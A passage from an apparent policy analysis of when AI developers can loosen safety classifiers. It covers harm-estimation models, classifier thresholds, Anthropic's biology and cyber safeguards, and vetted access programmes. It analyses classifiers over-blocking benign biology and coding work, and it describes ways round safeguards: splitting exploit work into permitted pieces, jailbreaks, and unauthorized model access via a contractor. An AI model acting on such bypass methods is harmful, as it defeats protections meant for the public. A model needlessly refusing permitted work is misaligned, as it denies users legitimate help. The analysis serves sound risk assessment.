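where f(t) describes how many attackers spend a time t on the project and p(t) is their chance of success if they do. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and again for a world with the model and its safeguards. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

The red-team results change p(t). Suppose an attacker needs *r* answers from the model and can use *Q* of them a day. Without safeguards, the work takes *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add E(*r*) days, the time red-teamers needed to get *r* answers past them, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success E(*r*) days later.

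The table gives a hypothetical example in which the safeguards triple the time that everything takes.

| How long the attacker keeps trying | Share of attackers | Chance of success without the model | With the model, no safeguards | With the model and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 4% |

With ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths from each success, the expected toll is 13 deaths a year without the model, 220 with the unprotected model and 61 with the safeguards on. The protected model adds 48 deaths a year, so it passes if the developer's limit is 50. But two thirds of the 61 deaths come from the tenth of attackers who keep trying for a year. If that group instead made up 12% of attackers, and the least patient group 58%, the model would add 54 deaths and fail. Red-teaming doesn't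 measure how patient real attackers are, so the developer can't use it to determine which figure is right.

Clymer and colleagues build their safety case around this calculation. The main claim is that the protected model adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. Several premises support this claim, and the evidence for them varies widely.

One premise is that the model can add serious risk only by helping novices follow one specified route to harm, such as producing a particular kind of pathogen. The evidence for this is experts' interpretation of the model's capability tests. If the experts overlook another route, the red team won't test it. The premise also excludes trained, well-funded groups, which may gain more from a model than novices do.

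The developer must then show that the red-teaming results don't overstate how well the safeguards work. That depends on how well it set up the exercise and on whether the model behaves the same in the test as after release. This is the best-supported part of the argument, since the developer can check whom it hired, how it paid them and what access they had.

A further premise is that the uplift model doesn't understate the risk. It relies on six assumptions:

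- Novices need at least two weeks of work to succeed.
- The number of attempts each year is fixed.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The model affects the risk only by changing how much time an attack takes.
- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
- They make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. That is easier for some than for others. The number of attempts isn't fixed, because more people may try if they hear that a model is useful for attacks. The developer can put in a higher number but has to guess how much higher. The attempts aren't independent either, because if one attacker publishes a jailbreak, everyone else's attempt becomes easier at once. The evidence offered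 for this whole premise is expert assessment.

The safety case also requires the developer to notice rising risk and correct it within a month. In a simulation with example settings, the risk exceeded the limit about three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. A month is therefore fast enough for a project that takes novices a long time, but it would be far too slow for a cyberattack that someone can prepare in a weekend. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

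Finally, the safeguards have to stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support this assumption with the developer's commitments and the observation that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. But when a developer restores a capability, it loosens the safeguards itself. It would have to repeat the red-teaming with the loosened safeguards before it could use this argument, because the old values of E(*r*) no longer apply.

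The weakest step in the argument is converting red-teaming hours into an estimate of harm. The developer can measure how long red-teamers take, but it has to estimate the number of attackers, their patience, their chance of success and the damage they would do. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution if a safety case depends heavily on its details, as a case does if it passes at 48 deaths and fails at 54.

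### Asking experts

Analysts ask people who know the subject to estimate the factors that nobody can measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes what the institute calls the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how that risk would change if language models gained certain abilities, and under various protective measures.

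In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. The estimate rose to 1.5% a year, or about one every 67 years, if models reached several hypothetical levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

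The study is useful to a developer because it estimates how much capable models would raise real-world risk, which tests of models don't measure. But its question covered the whole world and several abilities at once, so a developer can't use the answer to work out how much of the increase would come from loosening one classifier on one model, particularly if competitors already offer something similar.

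A median also hides disagreement. Suppose five experts put the risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 3% and 10%. Their median is 0.3%, but their mean is about 2.7%, roughly nine times as high. Using the median is sensible if the person who said 10% is probably wrong, but it discards useful information if that person knows something the others don't.

Forecasters rarely find out whether they were right about disasters, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues provided a partial check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how Active Site, which ran the trial, asked for forecasts of its results. The forecast for novices with AI was about five times too high, even though the experiment was already under way, and forecasting epidemics in 2028 is considerably harder.

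After the participants learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts, the range of their estimates of biological risk narrowed noticeably. The new evidence from the trial may explain part of this, but people who see that they disagree with a group often move towards it, whether or not the group is right. Separating the two effects would require the forecasters to update on the results without seeing one another's forecasts.

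SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models specific cyberattack scenarios rather than asking for one overall probability. It estimates the risk of each scenario without AI and divides the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that real attackers use, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. It then estimates how much AI would change the factors that determine the risk.

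Those estimates depend on how well models do on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. The premise is that experts can estimate how much more often attackers would succeed at a given step if a model could solve tasks of a given difficulty. SaferAI collected estimates with the *Delphi method*, in which people answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own. It combined the steps in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which factors influence which, with probabilities attached. A computer then repeatedly draws values for all the uncertain factors, which produces a range of possible harm instead of one number.

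This lets a reader find the source of a disagreement. Two analysts might agree that AI helps criminals write convincing emails but disagree about whether it helps them avoid detection, and the network shows how much that disagreement changes the total risk estimate. A developer can also update the estimate when a new model scores higher on the tests, but only while the tests are hard enough. Once models solve nearly every task, scores stop rising even if the danger continues to grow.

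SaferAI also used language models instead of human experts to produce estimates. This is cheap, and human experts have little time to fill in hundreds of probabilities. But ten answers from similar models are much less informative than ten independent opinions, because the models probably make the same mistakes. A developer that used its own model for this would also be relying on the product it wants to approve.

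### Should such numbers decide anything?

Clymer and colleagues argue that uncertain calculations are generally more helpful than none. A developer that approves a restoration has already judged that the risk is small enough, whether or not it writes that judgement down. If it cares only about lives and restores a capability that it expects to save 100 a year, it has implied that it expects the restoration to cause fewer than 100 deaths a year. Writing out the factors lets other people see which one most affects the estimate and object to it, which they can't do if the developer says only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

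One objection is that the result looks like a measurement. A manager whose limit is 20 deaths a year will probably approve a capability that is estimated to cause 10. With its uncertainty included, the same estimate runs from 0.1 to 1,000 deaths a year, and the upper end is 50 times the limit. The developer can publish the range, but a range that includes the limit doesn't settle the decision. It is still useful, because the manager can see from it that the answer depends on judgement and which factor would be most worth studying before deciding.

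An analyst can also adjust the inputs until they produce the desired answer. In the first example, halving each of the five factors cuts the result from 10 deaths a year to about 0.3. Each change could look reasonable by itself, since nobody knows any of the factors to within a factor of two. Excessive caution distorts the result in the other direction, because tripling each factor to be safe multiplies the result by 243. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this cautious would "cry wolf" and burden developers for no reason.

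People who favour numerical estimates can answer that unstated reasoning is even easier to manipulate. A developer can make it harder to tune the estimate by having people with no stake in the release choose the inputs, and by fixing those inputs before it sees the test results. It also has to publish the inputs so that critics can challenge them. If it publishes only the final figure, the calculation makes its decision look rigorous without the scrutiny that would justify that impression.

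A harder problem is that many of these estimates can never be checked. OpenAI could compare its predictions about GPT-5.4 with what happened after the release. But if the yearly risk of a catastrophic epidemic is 0.3%, there is a 97% chance of a decade without one, and if the risk is 1.5%, the chance is 86%. Experts who are wrong by a factor of five would probably never find out. Their estimates can still inform a decision, but they should carry less weight than estimates from a method with a record of being right.

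Expected deaths also leave out whether the deaths would happen all at once, which many people care about. Ten people dying every year and a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths have the same expected toll, but the second could overwhelm hospitals and might inspire imitators. A developer can set a separate limit on the chance of a catastrophe, but it would then need to estimate the probability of the worst outcomes, for which there is the least evidence.

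These objections apply much more to using a number as a pass mark than to using it to compare options. When a developer compares a strict classifier with a looser one, it can use the same guesses about attackers and damage for both. If those guesses make one estimate ten times too high, they make the other ten times too high as well, and the ratio between them is still right. This advantage disappears when the developer compares the added deaths with the benefits of restoring the capability, because an error in the number of attackers then changes only the estimate of deaths.

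The developer can also work backwards from the most risk it would accept. Suppose that limit is 50 expected deaths a year in the first example. With the other factors unchanged, the model's help would have to raise an attacker's chance of success by five percentage points to reach it. Experts who can't say whether the true figure is 0.5 points or one may still be able to say whether five is plausible. If they think it is, the developer has a specific reason to keep the restriction and knows which quantity to study.

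## Where should the line between allowed and blocked requests lie?

To restore a capability, developers usually loosen the classifier instead of switching it off, so that it allows some requests it used to block and still blocks the rest. They therefore often have to compare a strict classifier with a looser one. Where the boundary should lie depends on how likely a request is to be harmful, and on how bad it would be to block a harmless request or allow a harmful one.

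### The break-even point

Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm of allowing a harmful request, and B the benefit lost by blocking a harmless one. Allowing the request costs *p*H on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)B. The developer should block when *p*H is greater than (1 − *p*)B, which rearranges to:

*p* > B / (B + H)

Suppose that blocking a harmless biology question wastes $1 of someone's time (B), and that answering a harmful one has a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected cost of answering a harmful question (H) is then $10 million, which puts the line at 1/10,000,001. The developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-ten-million chance of being harmful, even though almost all requests near that line are harmless.

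If one biology request in a million comes from an attacker, the average request is ten times over the line, and a developer that can't tell the requests apart should block the whole subject. To allow a question about photosynthesis, however, a classifier only needs to establish that it is ten times less likely than average to come from an attacker. An attacker would also gain nothing from the answer, so H for that question is close to zero. The formula therefore supports blocking all of biology only as a stopgap.

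The line is only as reliable as the estimates used to set it. If H is ten times larger, the line is ten times lower, and estimates of H can easily be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The formula may be more useful for working out what a developer's existing line implies about H and B. A developer that blocks only requests with more than a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful is acting as if H were 999 times B, and critics can ask whether it believes that. Attackers also change *p* by adapting. Once a developer announces that it will allow clinical questions, attackers have a reason to pose as doctors.

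When a weaker model answers blocked requests, a harmless user loses only the difference between the two answers, but blocking also prevents only part of the harm, because an attacker gets the weaker answer too. Suppose the weaker model provides 90% of the benefit and 10% of the harm. Blocking then loses 0.1B of benefit and prevents 0.9H of harm, so the line drops to about one in 90 million and the developer should block even more requests. If the weaker model still provides 90% of the benefit but 99% of the harm, blocking prevents only 0.01H, and the line rises to about one in a million.

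Anthropic has changed this balance in biology. By August, it had replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with the stronger Opus 5 as the fallback for biology requests, although it says Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's level of biological ability. Harmless users now lose less when a request is blocked, but each block probably protects other people less. Anthropic was still using Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

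### Moving the boundary or retraining the classifier

A classifier in effect scores each request for how suspicious it looks, and the boundary is the score above which it blocks. Raising the boundary blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more harmful ones through. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error because it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests more accurately.

The next table uses invented figures to compare the options for 100 million biology requests, 100 of them harmful, with H set at ten million times B.

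| Option | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Total cost, in units of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 0 | 100 million | 100 million |
| Old classifier, strict boundary | 1 | 20 million | 30 million |
| Old classifier, looser boundary | 10 | 3 million | 103 million |
| Retrained classifier | 1 | 3 million | 13 million |

Starting from the strict boundary, the developer can cut false positives by 85% by either loosening the old classifier or retraining it. Harmless users would notice no difference between the two methods, which differ only in how many harmful requests they miss. Because of that difference, loosening more than triples the overall loss, making it slightly worse than blocking everything, while retraining cuts the loss by more than half.

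### How Anthropic reopened biology

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost every biology question. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the whole model by weeks or months, so it released the model for other subjects and accepted many false positives in biology.

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

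An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives an idea of how broad the block was. The tester took 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The classifier blocked all 15 from high-school biology, including one about natural selection among giraffes. It blocked 11 from virology, 9 from college chemistry and 8 from college medicine, but none from mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

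The results show that blocks fell unevenly across subjects. Anthropic's launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions was an average that included both accountants who never triggered the classifier and biology teachers who could hardly avoid triggering it. The results don't establish the tester's conclusion that the classifier did not seem to distinguish biological research from any mention of biology. The boundary was set so low that the classifier would have blocked both even if it scored them very differently. With 15 questions per subject, the gap between biology and virology could also be chance.

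Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's *constitution*, the set of rules that separates allowed from blocked content, and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented. Anthropic then used the rules to prepare new training data, retrained the classifier and announced the update on 7 August. In its own tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 now answered far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework, and helped healthcare professionals with more clinical tasks. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers therefore could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

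Anthropic gave much less evidence that the new classifier still catches harmful requests. It said it had verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but its August post includes no false-negative rate and no results from red-teaming the new version. Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving to let more harmless requests through, and according to the caption, the classifier had also become better at telling harmless from dual-use questions. Both changes probably happened, but without a false-negative rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 85% came from each.

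Such a rate would not be hard to produce. If the new classifier caught all of 300 varied harmful requests, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1% on its miss rate, at least for requests like those. Anthropic could publish that figure without revealing the requests.

In September, Anthropic described the 85% as the drop for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, so a virologist whose questions all concern virology may have seen no improvement at all.

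The model behind the classifiers also changed in September. According to Anthropic's system card, the 5.1 model handled requests about biological weapons worse than Mythos 5 did in long test conversations without the usual safeguards. The standing instructions in Anthropic's chat product and its other safeguards helped close the gap. Still, the classifiers have to catch more when the model itself declines less.

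### Four categories of cyber use

Anthropic says it screens all traffic with a fast check of the model's internal activity. Anything that looks related to cybersecurity goes to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic trains these classifiers to distinguish four categories of use.

| Category | Examples | Anthropic's aim for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding malware from security software | Block all of it |
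| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, spreading from one hacked machine to others, testing industrial control systems | Block it until better controls can limit it to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow it, and treat any block as a likely false positive |

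Some prohibited uses have legitimate purposes. For example, defenders regularly practise evading security software. Anthropic forbids this anyway because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do, so H is large compared with B.

For high-risk dual use, both H and B are large. This category includes *penetration testing*, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. A penetration tester and a criminal ask for the same things, and the difference is whether the system's owner has agreed, which the text of a request can't prove. A better classifier therefore does little to help, and the developer has to find out who is asking, for instance through a programme for verified users.

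Anthropic blocks both prohibited and high-risk tasks for the general public, so the distinction between them doesn't affect what those users can do. Ordinary programmers run into blocks on some low-risk dual-use tasks, and sometimes on benign ones when the safety margin is wide.

### Finding flaws without exploiting them

With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic moved finding vulnerabilities across the line between allowed and blocked requests. Under the earlier rule, Fable 5 was not supposed to find flaws that other widely available models couldn't. A classifier can't easily apply that rule, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has looked for it.

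The new rule allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the readable form that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the form that computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code, while searching a binary is more often an attacker's technique. Anthropic still blocks requests for penetration testing and for writing exploits.

This rule is easier to apply, but an attacker could get around it by having Fable 5.1 find a flaw in open-source software and another model write the exploit. Anyone can read the source code of such software, and Log4j, the component with the Log4Shell flaw, was open source.

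Testers from Trajectory Labs tried a similar division of labour. They worked for about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests to try to reproduce exploits for published flaws, but never got a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions they split the task into pieces that the rules allow, such as a repair and a test to confirm it. Four of those sessions produced an exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided. If so, an attacker would have gained little from Fable 5.1, but a rule applied to one request at a time can still miss a plan spread over many. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.2, check for patterns of misuse across several requests.

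In its announcement, Anthropic claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. It later gives a different measure, saying that people using Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that allows work the old rules blocked on purpose, so that part doesn't show that the classifier makes fewer mistakes. Another part may only undo the extra false alarms from the classifier added in June, because Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5's previous safeguards.

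There is also evidence that Fable 5.1 blocks requests more accurately than Fable 5. It blocked much less purely defensive coding, though more than Opus 5 did. Anthropic sampled this work from real traffic and used a language model to identify the defensive sessions, so the result depends on that model's classifications.

Anthropic published more about harmful cyber requests than it had about harmful biology requests. The classifiers reached the maximum score on its set of harmful cyber requests, so the false-negative rate on those examples was close to zero. Fable 5.1 was about as hard to defeat as Fable 5 for an automated attacker that could call the model up to 400 times per attempt. Another automated attacker, run by the testing company Gray Swan, tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two of the dual-use ones. The comparison between the two models under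 attack is more useful than the maximum score, because a classifier could become slightly weaker and still reach the maximum.

Anthropic also argues that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers consistently sent its cyber capability tests to the older model. But those tests involve building exploits, so the argument doesn't cover finding flaws in source code, which Fable 5.1 can now do itself.

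Anthropic loosened the restrictions again in November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. If the biology figures for this reduction and the earlier one are comparable, the two together would leave about 9% of the biology blocks at launch. Anthropic said the new safeguards were as robust as those of Fable 5.1. Also comparing them with the launch safeguards would be more reassuring, since small losses in robustness can add up over several versions.

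### What blocking costs

Safeguards that lower a model's average score only slightly can still block a toxicologist's main work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The gap was wider on a coding test in September, with 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1.

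Researchers have lost the most in biology. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic presented results from its Mythos and Opus models on tasks typical of early drug development, but acknowledged that it was blocking life-science research in its most capable model. Scientists outside its access programmes had to use a weaker model. Clinicians were better off after August, but before then a doctor might have lost Fable 5's help with a medical textbook question.

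For defenders, B can include damage from attacks, because a flaw they don't find may let an attacker in. Anthropic says that a security firm, which it doesn't name, found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. That suggests how much a defender could lose by having to use something else and how much an attacker could gain from access to Mythos 5.2, so the finding raises both B and H.

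These costs are a reason to set the line differently in different fields. If a wrongly blocked cyber request costs $100 in lost protection and a wrongly allowed one costs $100,000 on average, the line is at about a one in 1,000 chance that the request is harmful, far above the one in ten million of the biology example. Anthropic's policy is also broadly looser for cyber than for biology, since it lets the public search source code for flaws but not work on virology.

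Blocks also do more harm when a model works alone on a long task. If one harmless request in 1,000 trips the classifier, a job of 500 independent harmless requests has about a 39% chance of at least one block. Fallback may save the job, but not always. In the unsigned test, Claude Code returned an error when the classifier fired, and the tester warned that such an error could halt a larger job. On one benchmark of business tasks, Fable 5 scored zero wherever the safeguards intervened.

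Some users respond to these interventions by switching to other models. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Perla's business benefits when customers use several models, but his account is plausible. A harmless user may lose little by switching. But if an attacker switches to an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the block has prevented almost nothing, and Anthropic can no longer see what the attacker is doing. The platform operator in the chikungunya case also sent risky biology requests elsewhere.

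### Whether the visible costs distort the decision

A developer could be tempted to loosen a classifier too far, because the drawbacks of blocking are visible and immediate, while the harm it prevents is neither. This is a serious concern in biology, where harm can take years to appear. Anthropic's August post has the same imbalance, since it gives a percentage for the fallbacks Anthropic removed but only the word "generally" for the protection Anthropic kept.

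But many of the losses from blocking requests are hidden as well. Nobody complains about a flaw that defenders would have found with a better model, or about a medicine that a team never thought to test. People who gave up on Fable 5 in June don't appear in later counts of blocked requests. The harm that blocking prevents is also sometimes visible. Anthropic's classifier stopped the chikungunya grant application, and red-teamers can measure what a looser boundary would let through. The difference in visibility is also smaller in cybersecurity, where people tend to discover misuse sooner.

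The greater problem seems to be that the two errors hurt different people. A developer loses customers when it blocks too much, while other people suffer most of the damage when it blocks too little. The government can make the developer suffer for blocking too little, as it did in June when Anthropic lost its whole product for almost three weeks over a narrow bypass, but then the developer has a reason to block too much. Either way, whenever a developer moves the boundary, outsiders have good reason to ask for both error rates, measured on the same requests before and after the change.

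Counting blocks is a poor way to measure even the visible losses from blocking, because a blocked joke about babies counts the same as a block that sets a toxicologist's work back a week. The formula implies that a developer should first allow the requests where *p* and H are lowest, and Anthropic did begin with schoolwork and everyday medical questions. For the research it still blocks, B and H are both large, and *p* is hard to estimate from the text of a request. Allowing more of this research would therefore mostly replace false positives with false negatives, unless Anthropic also knows who is asking.

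## Can access be restored in stages and withdrawn again?

A developer that knows who is asking can restore a capability only to people it trusts. It can then admit more people if that goes well, or close the accounts of those who have access if it goes badly. This approach suits work such as virology and penetration testing, where the text of a request reveals little about its purpose.

### What vetting does to the odds

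Suppose 100,000 people apply to use a model without its usual filters, and one of them is malicious. The developer's checks reject 99% of malicious applicants and 10% of the others. About 90,000 honest people get in, and the attacker has a 1% chance of joining them. The probability that an admitted user is malicious is then

(0.00001 × 0.01) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.01 + 0.99999 × 0.9) ≈ 0.00000011

or about one in nine million. The checks have made each user about 90 times less likely to be malicious.

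Developers can restore access in stages by asking users for evidence that an attacker can't simply type into a prompt, such as proof of identity. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes but does not test a scheme that sorts a model's answers into risk categories and sets a check for each. In an example from pathogen biology, anyone can get basic knowledge, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Proof of identity costs less than $2 per user. It doesn't show that a user is harmless, but it may deter misuse, and it leaves a record for investigators. The scheme also makes it harder to split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, because unverified users don't get answers to the borderline ones either.

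The assumption that one applicant in 100,000 is malicious is the least reliable part of the calculation, because a programme that offers help with writing exploits will attract people who want exploits. If one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, one admitted user in 90,000 will be. If attackers also use false papers or a front company, so that the checks stop only half of them, that share rises to one in 1,800. A programme with 9,000 members would then contain about five attackers, and the model would refuse them far less often than it refuses the public.

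Honest members can also lose control of their accounts. If each of those 9,000 has a one-in-1,000 annual chance of having an account stolen, thieves will get an average of nine accounts a year, more than the number of attackers who got in by applying. Insiders are even harder to screen for, because vetting a company reveals little about each of its employees. The army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters worked with anthrax as part of his job.

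Some people may gain access without applying. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes a small group on a private Discord channel that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for giving the model to selected partners. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for a contractor of Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The other details come from Bloomberg's reporting.

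Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but was still using it when the story appeared. If that is right, Anthropic's vetting of its partners did not stop the group, which went around it. Monitoring for harmful requests would not have found the group either, so Anthropic would have had to notice that unauthorized people were logging in.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

In August 2026, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders, into two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), both are open to approved individuals and organisations that do authorised security work. OpenAI verifies members' identities, requires legal declarations from them, limits them to approved uses and monitors what they do. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device they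 must have with them to log in, so that nobody can get in with a stolen password alone.

Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, removes the classifiers around general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives GPT-5.6-Cyber to teams whose authorised work includes developing exploits or attacking systems to test them. OpenAI trained this version of Sol further to find unknown flaws, combine exploits and refuse fewer dual-use requests. OpenAI measured how often each model answered requests for advanced cyber work, such as bypassing a login.

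| Model and access | Advanced cyber requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on this test, so nearly all of Sol's refusals must come from its training. A Daybreak Blue member gets more help with ordinary defensive work but is about as restricted as the public on the most dangerous requests. One of OpenAI's example requests is for a tool that gets past a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Sol refuses to write it even with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complies. A thief could use such a tool, but a security tester might also need it to show a client what an intruder could steal.

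The 95% figure comes from OpenAI and measures willingness far more than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark. But Sol did better on ExploitBench under the standard turn limit, and at finding and reporting flaws. Sol therefore already had much of the ability that OpenAI restored to Daybreak Red members.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber three days after announcing that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* argues that the two decisions are consistent, because OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber only High and because its framework governs a model's capability, not who can use it. The second reason is overstated, because the framework allows OpenAI to argue that a model is safe if the people with access won't misuse it. The safety case for a model that completes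 95% of such requests depends heavily on that argument.

OpenAI doesn't vet everyone who benefits from the models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that companies including Accenture, IBM and Cisco can build the models into security products and use them in work for customers. OpenAI has to trust these companies to choose their customers carefully, or to design products that can't do much harm if misused.

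Access to Astra's cyber abilities followed a similar route. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that organisations in Daybreak were the first to get the model in September. On 5 November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, which Riley (2026) describes as an Astra model in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. A limited number of Red customers got it first, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which draws on CyberScoop and TechCrunch. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI also tightened the identity and account checks, and the model contacts OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

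OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* emphasises that the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. This training should stop the model from attacking systems its user never meant to test. It protects much less against a criminal, who can describe the victim's network as the authorised scope. OpenAI could make that lie harder by requiring users to prove they control a system before the model attacks it, for instance by placing a code on the system.

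### Anthropic's programmes

The US government has had more influence over who can use Anthropic's strongest models. It approved lists of organisations before and after the June suspension. In September, Anthropic still offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, and was working with the government to admit others in the US and other countries.

Anthropic is replacing these lists with two programmes that people can apply to. The Cyber Verification Program is for defensive security work. In September it offered Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos-class models soon. The Life Sciences Verification Program lets professionals use Mythos 5.1 for biological research and development. Its members get safeguards designed for that work, and all other safeguards stay in place, so an approved biologist should not also get a model that writes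 exploits. By 27 August Anthropic had enrolled the first participants.

Anthropic's September announcement describes the members as vetted but doesn't list what they must show, so it is hard to judge how many attackers the checks would stop. The announcement is clearer about monitoring. Once Anthropic's new system lets business customers store their own data, those customers will normally also do any human review.

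This could help with insiders, because a bank knows better than Anthropic whether an employee was supposed to be testing a payment system. But it works poorly if the reviewers themselves are misusing the model, or if the bank would rather not report an embarrassing incident.

Anthropic also restores part of the capability through a product. Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. The customer benefits from a stronger model but can't ask it for anything else. The remaining danger is that someone could submit a target's code and learn its flaws from the suggested repairs.

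Google also started with a limited group. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September the company withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being.

### What a stage can teach

A developer may plan to admit more people if the first group causes no trouble. But if 10,000 users go a year without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 users a year, by the rule of three. Ten million users could therefore cause up to about 3,000 incidents a year. The next table shows the chance that a stage reveals a problem at least once.

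| Share of users affected | 100 users | 10,000 users | 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

With 10,000 users, the developer will almost certainly discover that a classifier keeps blocking a popular programming tool, or that many users share accounts, but it will probably miss the one user in a million who is planning an attack on a water utility.

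Vetting makes the early stages even less informative about attackers. In the first example, the checks made members about 90 times less likely than applicants to be malicious. If the public contains the same share of attackers as the applicants did, 10,000 vetted members will include about as many attackers as 110 ordinary users. A year without incidents among those members is a good reason to admit more people through the same checks, but almost no reason to drop the checks.

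A developer that wants to learn how the public would use the capability could instead give it to a random 1% of ordinary users and check whether they attempt more jailbreaks or have more accounts banned than the other 99%. This would be a fairer test, though an attacker who opened 100 accounts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one into the trial. The trial would also be much riskier than admitting known defenders, so it makes sense only for abilities the developer already thinks are fairly safe, such as answering clinical questions.

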